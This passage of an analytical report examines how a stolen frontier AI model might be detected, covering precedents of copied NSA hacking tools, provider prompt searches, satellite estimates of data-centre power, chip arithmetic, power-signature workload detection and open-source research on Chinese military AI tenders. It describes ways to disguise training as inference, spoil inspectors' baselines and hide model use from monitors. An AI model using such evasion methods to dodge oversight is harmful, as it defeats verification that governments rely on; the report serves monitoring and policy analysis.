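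Symantec dated Buckeye's first known use of the tools to 31 March 2016, against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later the hackers attacked an educational institution in Belgium. They were installing a version of DoublePulsar, a hidden program that lets an intruder back into a computer. Symantec could publicly identify it because the Shadow Brokers had published another version to compare it with. An outside analyst who found it in 2016 would have seen clever malware with no obvious sign that Americans had written it.

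Unlike the leaked version, Buckeye's worked on newer releases of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, possibly added by the original developers. Buckeye also never used the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had obtained only a few of them.

Symantec couldn't establish how Buckeye got the tools. It thought Buckeye might have rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an Equation Group attack, and considered a poorly secured server or a disloyal insider less likely. The European Union's cybersecurity team, CERT-EU (2019), also listed the method as unknown.

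Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, but somebody continued to use the tools until at least September 2018. Symantec didn't know whether this was Buckeye under another guise or a group that had received the tools from it. Chinese groups often share tools, according to *Cyber menu 2025* from RIA, Estonia's cybersecurity authority, so finding a tool doesn't show who is using it. The same would be true of a stolen model once its first holder passed it on.

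Another case provided better evidence of copying. Lockheed Martin's security team caught an attack that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Windows and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the attack to the Chinese group APT31. Nearly four years later, *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) showed that APT31's program, which the paper calls Jian, was a copy of an Equation Group program called EpMe.

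Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen, of the Israeli security company Check Point, looked for choices that had nothing to do with the flaw. Both programs created a window named "h", used the same print-job number and contained the same two-character string, which speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean all found meaningless. Changing these details made no difference to the attack. The programs also arranged their data in memory in the same order, although other orders would have worked.

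Mistakes in Jian showed that APT31 had copied the Equation Group's EpMe, not the reverse. Jian included code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code had a purpose in EpMe, which shared parts with a related program that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's developers had apparently copied it without understanding why it was there. A date stamp placed Jian in October 2014, and EpMe existed by 2013.

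Itkin and Cohen concluded that the Chinese group APT31 must have had the actual files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. They suggested three ways it could have captured them: when the American Equation Group attacked a Chinese target, while watching a third party's network that the Equation Group had also entered, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own systems. A Check Point researcher told Threatpost that the company had no evidence about how APT31 got the files. The report's full title uses the word "stole", but in the first two scenarios the Equation Group had put the exploit on a network where APT31 could pick it up.

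This precedent suggests that copies can be recognised, but perhaps not in time. Buckeye's use of American tools became public three years after it began, and Jian's origin became public more than six years after the copying. If free models are only about half a year behind the best private ones, a stolen model would be long out of date by then. The NSA may have recognised its own tools much earlier, but it had good reason to keep quiet.

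A stolen model would also be harder for defenders to obtain than Jian was. Jian had to run on the victim's computer, where Lockheed Martin's staff could obtain it, while a model can stay in the thief's data centre and send out only commands. Defenders might obtain the stolen weights if hackers installed them on a hijacked server, as the group UNC6508 did with a free model. But a state would have little reason to risk that with a frontier model, and few hijacked servers would have enough chips to run one.

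### Which uses would come to light

An investigator who suspects that hackers used a frontier model can ask its provider to search users' prompts for the names of the victims' computers. An agent's prompts usually have to identify the machines it is attacking, so if the hackers rented the model, the prompts sent to the provider should contain those names. A match would show that the hackers had used the provider's service, so the attack could be explained without theft of the model.

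If none of the leading providers finds a match, the hackers may have run their own copy, but they may also have used a free model or an account whose prompts the provider doesn't store. The failed search is stronger evidence that they ran their own copy if the attack required skills that no free model has. Even then, the attack could be the work of exceptional human hackers, a private model from the hackers' own country, or a stolen model. As publicly described, neither GTG-1002 nor the Taiwanese intrusion clearly required such skills.

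Outsiders are therefore most likely to discover a stolen model when it is used in a large automated campaign, especially one that shows unusual skill or whose operators leave a server open. They would probably miss a model that only helps to prepare attacks. A laboratory could run the model on its own machines to search software for flaws, and the victims would see only the finished exploit, which a person could also have written.

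Malware may also become less useful as evidence. Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* discusses a suspected Chinese group, which the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite, that built seven families of remote-access programs with some help from AI. Five of the families were previously undocumented. Analysts often link attacks by their shared code, which is harder when a group can easily write new code for each operation. They would then struggle to identify the hackers, and even more to identify the model the hackers used.

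Even in an easily detected campaign, hackers could do some of the model's work on their own computers. GTG-1002 used Claude to sort through stolen data, and Anthropic could see it doing so. With its own copy of the model, the group could have transferred the files to its own systems first and sorted them there. Military planning, weapons research and the training of student models needn't involve a victim's computers at all, so cyberattack investigators wouldn't normally come across them.

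## Chips, buildings and electricity

Anyone who uses a stolen model has to run it on chips. Chips need electricity and cooling, and thousands of them need a large building, so an intelligence service can look for the chips even when it can't see what they are being used for. This is a good way to estimate how much computing power a rival has, but it is much less useful for finding one stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

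### What satellite images show

Private companies sell satellite images sharp enough for an analyst to count the fans on a data centre's roof. *Methodology*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains how its staff estimate computing power from such images. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory.

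The cooling units are the most useful, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat that the building must remove. The staff estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type and size. They multiply this by the number of units and allow for heat from other equipment, such as lighting, to get the *IT power*, the electricity available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

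Estimating the number of chips from the power takes more guesswork, because analysts can't see which chips are inside. They usually infer the type from what the owner could have bought a few months before the building opened. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of what the rest of the server uses. Epoch AI converts the total into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

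Epoch AI thinks that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. The errors can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In a study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images and public documents. They excluded the northern part of the campus because its roofs have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Elsewhere they found four apparently finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene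 la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked this figure against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

A finished building may still be idle, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of activity. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving. By November 2026 they judged that three of the four buildings were running.

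The three buildings held an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, even though Huawei has publicised the site and analysts have photographed it repeatedly.

The directory entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, puts the three running buildings at 170 MW and expects 216 MW once the fourth opens. The second figure is lower than the 286 MW of cooling because Epoch AI assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are in use, a rate that was reported for the area and can't be determined from images of the roof.

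Cottier and Bye also assume that Huawei filled its own buildings with its own chips. This is sensible for Huawei, but the estimate of computing capacity depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) each, compared with about 2.1 kW at Horinger. With chips as efficient as Google's, Horinger's 170 MW could support about 140,000 H100-equivalents with no visible change to the roofs.

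### Buying, smuggling and renting chips

Chips may be easier to count when they leave the factory than after installation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, while developers can increasingly spread a training run over many scattered buildings.

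Some chips never appear in official sales to the country that uses them. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told a committee of the US House of Representatives that restricted chips reach China through distributors, shell companies, freight forwarders and ports in Southeast Asia. He also described a legal gap through which a Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent remote access to thousands of identical ones in a data centre abroad. Feith, who wants tighter export controls, gave no count of smuggled or rented chips.

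An intercepted shipment can reveal the type and number of chips and sometimes the buyer, but not what the buyer plans to run. Chinese laboratories want Nvidia chips for ordinary reasons, so smuggling is poor evidence of model theft. It would be stronger evidence if the buyer had no obvious need for such chips, or if the order closely matched the hardware that a stolen model's software was written for. A thief who has only Huawei chips would have to adapt that software.

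A cloud company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips they rent and how much data enters and leaves. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 16 chips would cost about $23,000 a month, which wouldn't stand out among the company's customers, while 8,000 would cost about $11.5 million. An investigator could follow payments of that size, but they would look the same whether the customer was running a stolen model or a free one. A state would have good reason to keep stolen weights off a foreign company's machines, because the company or its government might copy them. Criminals with no data centre of their own might accept that risk.

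### How many chips a stolen model needs

A rough calculation shows how much less computing a thief needs than the original developer did. It depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training run | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | A round figure for a frontier model; developers seldom publish theirs |
| Useful work per chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | About a fifth of an H100's 8-bit peak; a good team may do better |
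| Length of the training run | 100 days | A patient developer could take longer with fewer chips |
| Size of the model | One trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each | A guess, since the leading American companies keep this private |
| Memory per chip | 80 gigabytes | The standard H100; newer chips have more |
| Speed of each agent | 50 tokens a second | A busy agent writing continuously |
| Output of 16 chips | 10,000 tokens a second | Varies greatly with the model's design |
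| Power per chip | 1.25 kW, including its share of the server | Close to the Omaha estimate; Huawei's chips need more |

In a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Completing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time would therefore take about 145,000 chips and about 180 MW. On the same assumptions, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would need about 180 days, with a range of about 100 to 400 days across Epoch AI's estimates for the site. Even for training, then, imagery may not be enough to tell whether a rival could finish a model this year or next.

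To run the model, the thief mainly needs enough memory to hold its weights. A trillion weights take up one terabyte if each is stored in 8 bits, or one byte. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so two servers can hold the model with some space left for work in progress. Those 16 chips draw about 20 kW, roughly as much as eight electric kettles, and could serve 200 agents at once. A model five times as large would need about ten servers, which would still fit in one room.

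A state might want many more agents than that. If 100,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, they produce five million tokens a second. That takes 500 pairs of servers (8,000 chips) and about 10 MW of power.

The output of 10,000 tokens a second is the least certain number here. To produce a token, a model performs about two operations for each weight it uses. If it used all trillion weights for every token, 16 chips could produce at most 3,200 tokens a second at the assumed speed, and the 100,000 agents would need at least 25,000 chips. With a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 50 billion weights for each token, the limit rises to 64,000 tokens a second, though reading weights from memory slows real servers down. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 14,800 tokens a second, or nearly 30,000 for 16 chips. Its model was somewhat smaller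 than the one assumed here, and DeepSeek spread each copy over many servers to gain speed.

The calculation also leaves out the text that agents read. A hacking agent may read far more text than it writes, and processing that text uses chips too, although servers can store and reuse some of the results.

| Case | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model, 200 agents | 16 | 20 kW |
| 100,000 agents | 8,000 | 10 MW |
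| 100,000 agents, three times the assumed output | 2,700 | 3.3 MW |
| 100,000 agents, a fifth of the assumed output | 40,000 | 50 MW |
| 100,000 agents on Horinger's mix of Huawei chips | 11,000 | 17 MW |
| A million agents | 80,000 | 100 MW |
| Training in 100 days | 145,000 | 180 MW |
| Training in 100 days, twice the useful work per chip | 72,000 | 90 MW |

Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to the IT power, according to Epoch AI, so a building with 8,000 chips might need 12 to 15 MW. None of this changes the main result, which is that running one copy of a stolen model takes several thousand times fewer chips than training it. Even running 100,000 agents probably takes fewer chips than the training run did.

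### What monitoring can rule out

In a country with a large computing industry, 10 MW is almost impossible to notice from outside. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres in China and puts their capacity at over 24 GW. The 10 MW used by the 100,000 agents would be about 1/2,400 of that. Published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of 15, so nobody would find the agents by looking for unaccounted-for power use.

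The same is true of a single large site. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates for Horinger is 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 13 operations of 8,000 chips each. A thief could also choose a building that is hard to measure. Epoch AI says standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Smaller sites may go unnoticed. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its directory covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

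Training a frontier model in secret would take much more effort than hiding a stolen one, which can run in an ordinary building alongside other work. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hidden sites with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. It finds underwater sites technically feasible but very hard to maintain, since training on that scale needs a lot of hands-on repair. Satellites would probably spot the construction, though the finished site would be much harder to detect. Builders could disguise an underground site as a mine, and technicians could reach the machines more easily than underwater.

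Useful training can be small enough to go unnoticed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* describes how Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, used 16 chips to train a model to analyse satellite images. Outsiders know the number of chips because the company's researchers published it in a paper.

Monitoring can put an upper limit on estimates of how widely a rival is using a stolen model. If investigators were sure that a criminal gang had only 64 chips, they could conclude that it was running at most about 800 agents under the same assumptions, which would help them decide how worried to be. The limit is much less useful for China. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each about three-quarters as powerful as an H100. By the same arithmetic, those chips alone could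 run more than eight million agents.

Heavy use of a stolen model would still displace other work. Feith notes that Chinese AI companies regularly name access to advanced chips among their greatest constraints. If a laboratory moved 40,000 chips to a secret project, its public service might slow or its next model might be late. An analyst who noticed this would have reason to investigate, but chip shortages and failed training runs have the same effects.

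### Telling training from inference

An analyst who knows only how many chips a rival's building holds could easily guess wrong about what they are for. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for the same type of chip at Horinger, these would equal about 78,000 H100s, enough to finish the training run above in about six months. But people familiar with the plan say DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them.

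*Workload classification* means using physical signs, such as power use and network traffic, to work out what kind of job chips are doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that frontier training might be recognisable from the number of chips, their steady use near full speed and the pattern of messages between them.

During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results before starting the next step, often about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls with this cycle. During inference, servers answer requests as they arrive, so their power use is less regular.

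Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. A program trained on these samples could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They then tried to disguise training as inference. The best disguise mixed decoy inference with small updates made by LoRA, the low-compute training method. The program detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

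An inspector can also record a GPU's supply current while it runs the work an operator has declared, then treat any different readings as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this method on one H200. The check caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds. But the inspector has to make the first recordings on the operator's hardware, and the operator can spoil them. In one test, adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold made the check miss one kind of disguised training completely.

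A meter on a whole building is less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in a facility's total power use. Their method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. An operator who varied the work in each step could hide training in many five-minute periods, but needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. The method still detected at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs within a day. The power data were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other computing with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

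The meter has to take frequent readings. Detection fell to about a third when the meter averaged its readings over one second instead of half a second, so an ordinary electricity meter that logs consumption every few minutes would be useless. An intelligence service that broke into a grid company's records would probably find only infrequent readings like these. A spy who could attach a probe to a rival's servers would get much better data, but might learn more by copying the servers' files.

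### Why stolen inference looks ordinary

A more basic limitation is that these studies of power use aim to distinguish hidden training from inference, which they treat as innocent. A thief who runs stolen weights is doing inference, so even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag it.

Chips do the same arithmetic whoever trained the weights. Their power use depends on the model's size and design and on how many requests arrive, so a stolen model should draw power much like a downloaded one of similar design. If an operator had declared exactly which model it was running, Kimpson's method might reveal a substitution. But the method has not been shown to distinguish models that closely, and a state hiding a theft is unlikely to let an inspector record its servers.

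A sensor close enough to the chips might reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier experiments in which researchers recovered a neural network's architecture, and sometimes its weights, from power use or magnetic signals. An architecture that matched an American company's unpublished design would be good evidence of theft, although the thief might have taken the design without the weights. Recovering the weights would allow the direct comparison that outsiders can rarely make, but this would be far harder with a frontier model in a guarded building than with a network in a laboratory.

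Network traffic has the same weakness. Chips that train together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that only produce text need to send very little outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent secret training, by giving groups of chips outside connections fast enough for text but too slow for training. The same difference makes a stolen model harder to find when it is only producing text. If 100,000 agents together write five million tokens a second, at roughly four characters a token, their output is about 20 megabytes of plain text a second, which a fast home internet connection could carry.

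If the thief trains a student model, a detector might notice the training, but not that a stolen model supplied the data.

### What the verification studies assume

Most research on observing other countries' AI computing concerns treaties, under which states would agree to some monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

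A state that denies having stolen a model won't let anyone install sensors or interview its engineers. Of the six layers, intelligence activities are the only one that Baker and colleagues say a country may be able to carry out alone, and they call the effectiveness of these activities unclear. They treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. Scher and Thiergart likewise conclude that verification needs some participation from the monitored countries, and that most of the methods they examined require years of further research.

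The studies also concentrate on large amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to the use of thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller projects. Their study would cover the operation with 8,000 chips if it lasted long enough, but not the two servers that can run a single copy.

Scher and Thiergart call monitoring inference difficult because inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. Their most promising solution is to secure the weights so well that they can't leave a data centre, and then watch that data centre closely. This no longer works once somebody has stolen the weights, because the model can then run in other buildings.

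## Published research, procurement and hiring

Open-source analysts study a laboratory's research papers, patents, server purchases and job advertisements for evidence that satellite images can't provide, such as which model it runs. They compare these records with what the laboratory claims about itself. The work is cheap, and other analysts can often check it. It gives a fair picture of a foreign AI programme as a whole, but it is much less likely to expose a stolen model, because whoever holds the model decides what to publish.

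### What each kind of document can show

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) is a typical survey of a whole country's AI sector. The company, which sells threat intelligence, compared funding, regulation, talent, patents, computing power and test results, and judged Chinese models to be three to six months behind American ones. To see who was doing leading research, it counted papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2024. Tsinghua University had 643, Huawei had 228, and a research academy of the state-owned missile maker CASIC had nine.

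Counts like these help an analyst decide which institutions to watch. Finding a stolen model takes more specific clues, and the table lists some that each source might provide. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Source | What it could show about a stolen model | Usual delay | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | An outside model named as a tool; a design known only to the victim | Weeks for company papers, one to two years for military ones | Authors exaggerate, or misunderstand the model they used |
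| Reports on a new model | Too little training to explain its results | Days | Companies leave out data sources and failed experiments |
| Patents | A plan to adapt a model to a task | Up to 18 months after filing | Nobody may have built the invention |
| Tenders | A server much larger than the named model needs | Days, and before the purchase | Buyers cancel, or reuse wording from other tenders |
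| Company records | Ties between a laboratory and a military contractor | Months | Shell companies; firms with similar names |
| Job advertisements | Hiring to run and adapt a large model, without the staff to train one | Days, often ahead of the work | Firms boast, and advertise posts they never fill |
| Researchers' movements | An engineer who moves from the victim to the suspected holder | Weeks to a year | Most people change jobs for ordinary reasons; many share a name |

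Researchers sometimes publish things that a careful institution would hide. The review of Chinese papers carried by NDTV includes one from the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry. Its researchers wrote that they had used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a program that monitors social media. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the researchers published evidence, under their own names, that they had got round its restrictions. An academic might name a stolen model as openly if nobody had explained where it came from. But a state would probably limit a stolen frontier model to cleared staff, who would know not to mention it in a paper.

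Patents are better evidence of what an organisation hopes to do than of what it does. Recorded Future (2025) also studied Chinese military applications of generative AI, and describes a patent application that a state-owned defence institute filed in December 2024. The institute proposed to train a military language model on material from human sources, intercepts and satellites. It is unclear whether any intelligence service would hand over such data.

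### Military use in papers and tenders

ChatBIT, a military tool that Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama, shows how late evidence from published research can arrive. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. The paper describing ChatBIT came out in June 2024, and Pomfret and Pang reported on it for Reuters that November. By then, Meta had released several stronger models.

The researchers trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta executive called "a drop in the ocean". They claimed that it beat some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4 but didn't explain how they had measured this. ChatBIT is good evidence that people at military institutions were experimenting with an American model in 2024, but it gives little reason to think the army gained much from doing so.

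Tenders are more useful in one respect, because buyers have to describe what they want. In the largest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set using keywords and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so the PLA seems to have been experimenting.

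In a separate study, CSET found 2,857 notices of contracts awarded in the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. The gap between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards suggests that many requests didn't lead to contracts, or that the PLA doesn't publish all its awards. Either way, an analyst shouldn't count a tender as a working system.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents in which the PLA asked for DeepSeek over six months of 2025. The procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in that time, so these are a tiny share. Reuters found a dozen such tenders from that year and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It couldn't verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld, which ran the same story. The two sets of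 tenders probably overlap, so their counts can't be added together.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, gives more detail on individual requests. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information and analyse flight paths. Another request was for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model.

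DeepSeek made its only model of the size named in that last request by further training Meta's Llama on answers from R1. The laboratory had therefore almost certainly asked for American weights under a Chinese name, perhaps without knowing it. Running one copy of a stolen model with a trillion weights would also take about sixteen H100s, so an order for that purpose could look exactly like this one.

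The newest evidence comes from a joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice of 10 July in which the PLA sought DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a network where soldiers practise hacking. McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice published in Anhui Province in March 2025, so the two notices may be for the same project. A request for comments in May called for four Chinese model families to run on an internal network without internet access. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

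They also reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, the developer also known as Z.AI, several times. They inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that there was a channel between the unit and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, which could have been anything from a shared model to an ordinary sales pitch.

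None of these tenders mentions a stolen model, which is to be expected. Many units are content to ask for free Chinese models, which makes it less likely that a stolen one is in wide use. The units with the best reason to want a stolen model, such as the hacking units of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, are probably also the least likely to mention it in a tender.

Military authors can also get basic facts wrong. Jamestown cites experts from a PLA artillery academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small platforms and the "more compact" V3 better suited. R1 and V3 are the same size, since DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Either the experts or Jamestown, in summarizing them, confused these with other models, and an analyst who believed the passage would draw the wrong conclusions about what those platforms can carry.

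### The input-output test

Analysts can also use the documents together to compare a laboratory's inputs, mainly chips, staff and methods, with its output, the models. If the models improve faster than the known inputs explain, the laboratory is getting help from something outsiders can't see, which could be a stolen model.

The comparison needs a common unit, usually the computation used in training. Let *C* be the computation that the laboratory's known chips could supply, and *R* the amount that another developer needed to reach the same results *t* months earlier. Better methods reduce the amount needed over time. If they halve it every *h* months, the laboratory should now need only *R* ÷ 2^(t/h). The factor left unexplained is

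*U* = *R* ÷ (*C* × 2^(t/h)).

If *U* is about 1, the known inputs are enough.

Suppose a laboratory's new model matches one that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations a year earlier, but the laboratory's chips could supply only 5 × 10²⁴, a tenth as many. With the eight-month halving time given earlier for 2012 to 2023, a year of progress accounts for a factor of about 2.8. *U* is then about 3.5, as if the laboratory had three and a half times the chips it is known to have.

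Errors in the estimates could account for that suspicious-looking result. The estimated halving time ranges from about 5 to 14 months, which puts *U* between 1.9 and 5.5. An estimate of the laboratory's chips could also easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. *U* could therefore be anywhere from about 1, which would leave nothing to explain, to about 11.

If a gap does remain, several innocent or less serious explanations have to be ruled out before theft.

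| Explanation | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Outsiders repeat the published method and get a similar gain |
| Distillation through an interface | Gains follow the teacher's release and slow when its provider blocks accounts |
| Undeclared or rented chips | Shipping and payment records; large training runs stall when the laboratory loses access |
| Selective benchmarks | Scores fall on new tests that the laboratory hasn't seen |
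| Stolen weights | The gain depends on a model that no customer could query; the weights match |

Better algorithms are the hardest of these to rule out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody could find every cluster of that size, so a small team can make an important discovery on hardware that no analyst has counted. The team would need many more chips to check that the idea works at full scale.

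Published research is useful evidence because competitors can test it. Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee in April that distillation does "not fully explain" China's progress. He pointed to technical papers that American researchers recognise as real innovations. Z.AI, for instance, tested a DeepSeek design at its own expense by building it into its own product. The design reduces the computing needed for long texts.

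The House committees went further than Chan, concluding that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The two views are compatible, since "much" allows for other causes. Chan lists efficiency, smuggled chips, overseas computing and distillation as likely causes but doesn't say how much each contributed, which seems hard to determine from public documents.

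American policy may soon provide a better test. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and American developers are trying to block distillation. Chan, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects that losing access to American models would slow the smaller updates first, because distilled data is most useful in the later stages of training, while losing chips would delay the flagship models, which need large training runs. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but a person familiar with its operations said that the wait could grow to over a year if the company had no overseas computing.

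If a laboratory kept releasing updates at the same pace after every American provider had cut it off, analysts would have to ask where its training data came from. It might have undetected accounts, a free model good enough to learn from, or a stolen model. A delay in its flagship model would be weak evidence against theft, since a laboratory with stolen weights would still need chips to train its own model.

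Even a convincing gap usually wouldn't distinguish theft from distillation, because both give a laboratory the benefit of somebody else's training. Dates are sometimes more helpful. If the gain appears before the suspected teacher model is on sale, the laboratory can't have distilled it through false accounts, which leaves theft, an insider, or the laboratory's own work.

### DeepSeek as a test case

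DeepSeek's rise is the best-known example of a surprise that open sources pointed to in advance. No one has shown that it involved stolen weights, but it tests whether analysts notice what a laboratory publishes.

Analysts could have run the input-output test on DeepSeek's V3 the day it came out, 26 December 2024. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight used. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for that run. Each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for the Nvidia H800s DeepSeek said it used. Its 2,048 chips would have finished in 54 days.

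The published figures are consistent with each other and can explain the final run without any hidden chips. This was a reason to take the company seriously, though it doesn't prove the figures are true. The figures also don't cover earlier experiments or the origin of the training data.

There had been earlier signs. In 2023 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 graphics chips, and that one of them was High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. In February 2024 DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning method that it later used for R1. In May it released V2 at a price so low that Alibaba and other Chinese rivals cut theirs. In November it released a preview of its reasoning model, two months before it released R1.

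Some people did notice DeepSeek. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an early 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, names the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had written about the company several times, and mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using its chatbot by autumn 2024. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, who had to match its prices, also noticed.

Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said they were surprised. The stock market took even longer to react. According to Recorded Future, Nvidia lost $593 billion in value in the week after R1's release on 20 January, a month after DeepSeek had published V3's training cost.

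The Cipher Brief's explanation is that American intelligence agencies still spend most of their effort on traditional security threats rather than on foreign companies, and that their analysts have to clear bureaucratic hurdles before they can talk to American industry, where the expertise is. This is plausible, but the piece is also a call for more resources and authority for such work. The agencies' own reports from 2024 are secret, and they may include a warning that nobody read.

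Some of the signs cited in The Cipher Brief may stand out only because everyone now knows about DeepSeek's success. The piece suggests that analysts could have started with Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, because it subsidises computing for AI developers, but Hangzhou is also home to Alibaba and many start-ups. The "massive" new office that Chinese media described measured 1,950 square metres, enough for perhaps 200 people. China's regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by January 2025, and many of the companies behind them must have had admiring profiles in the press.

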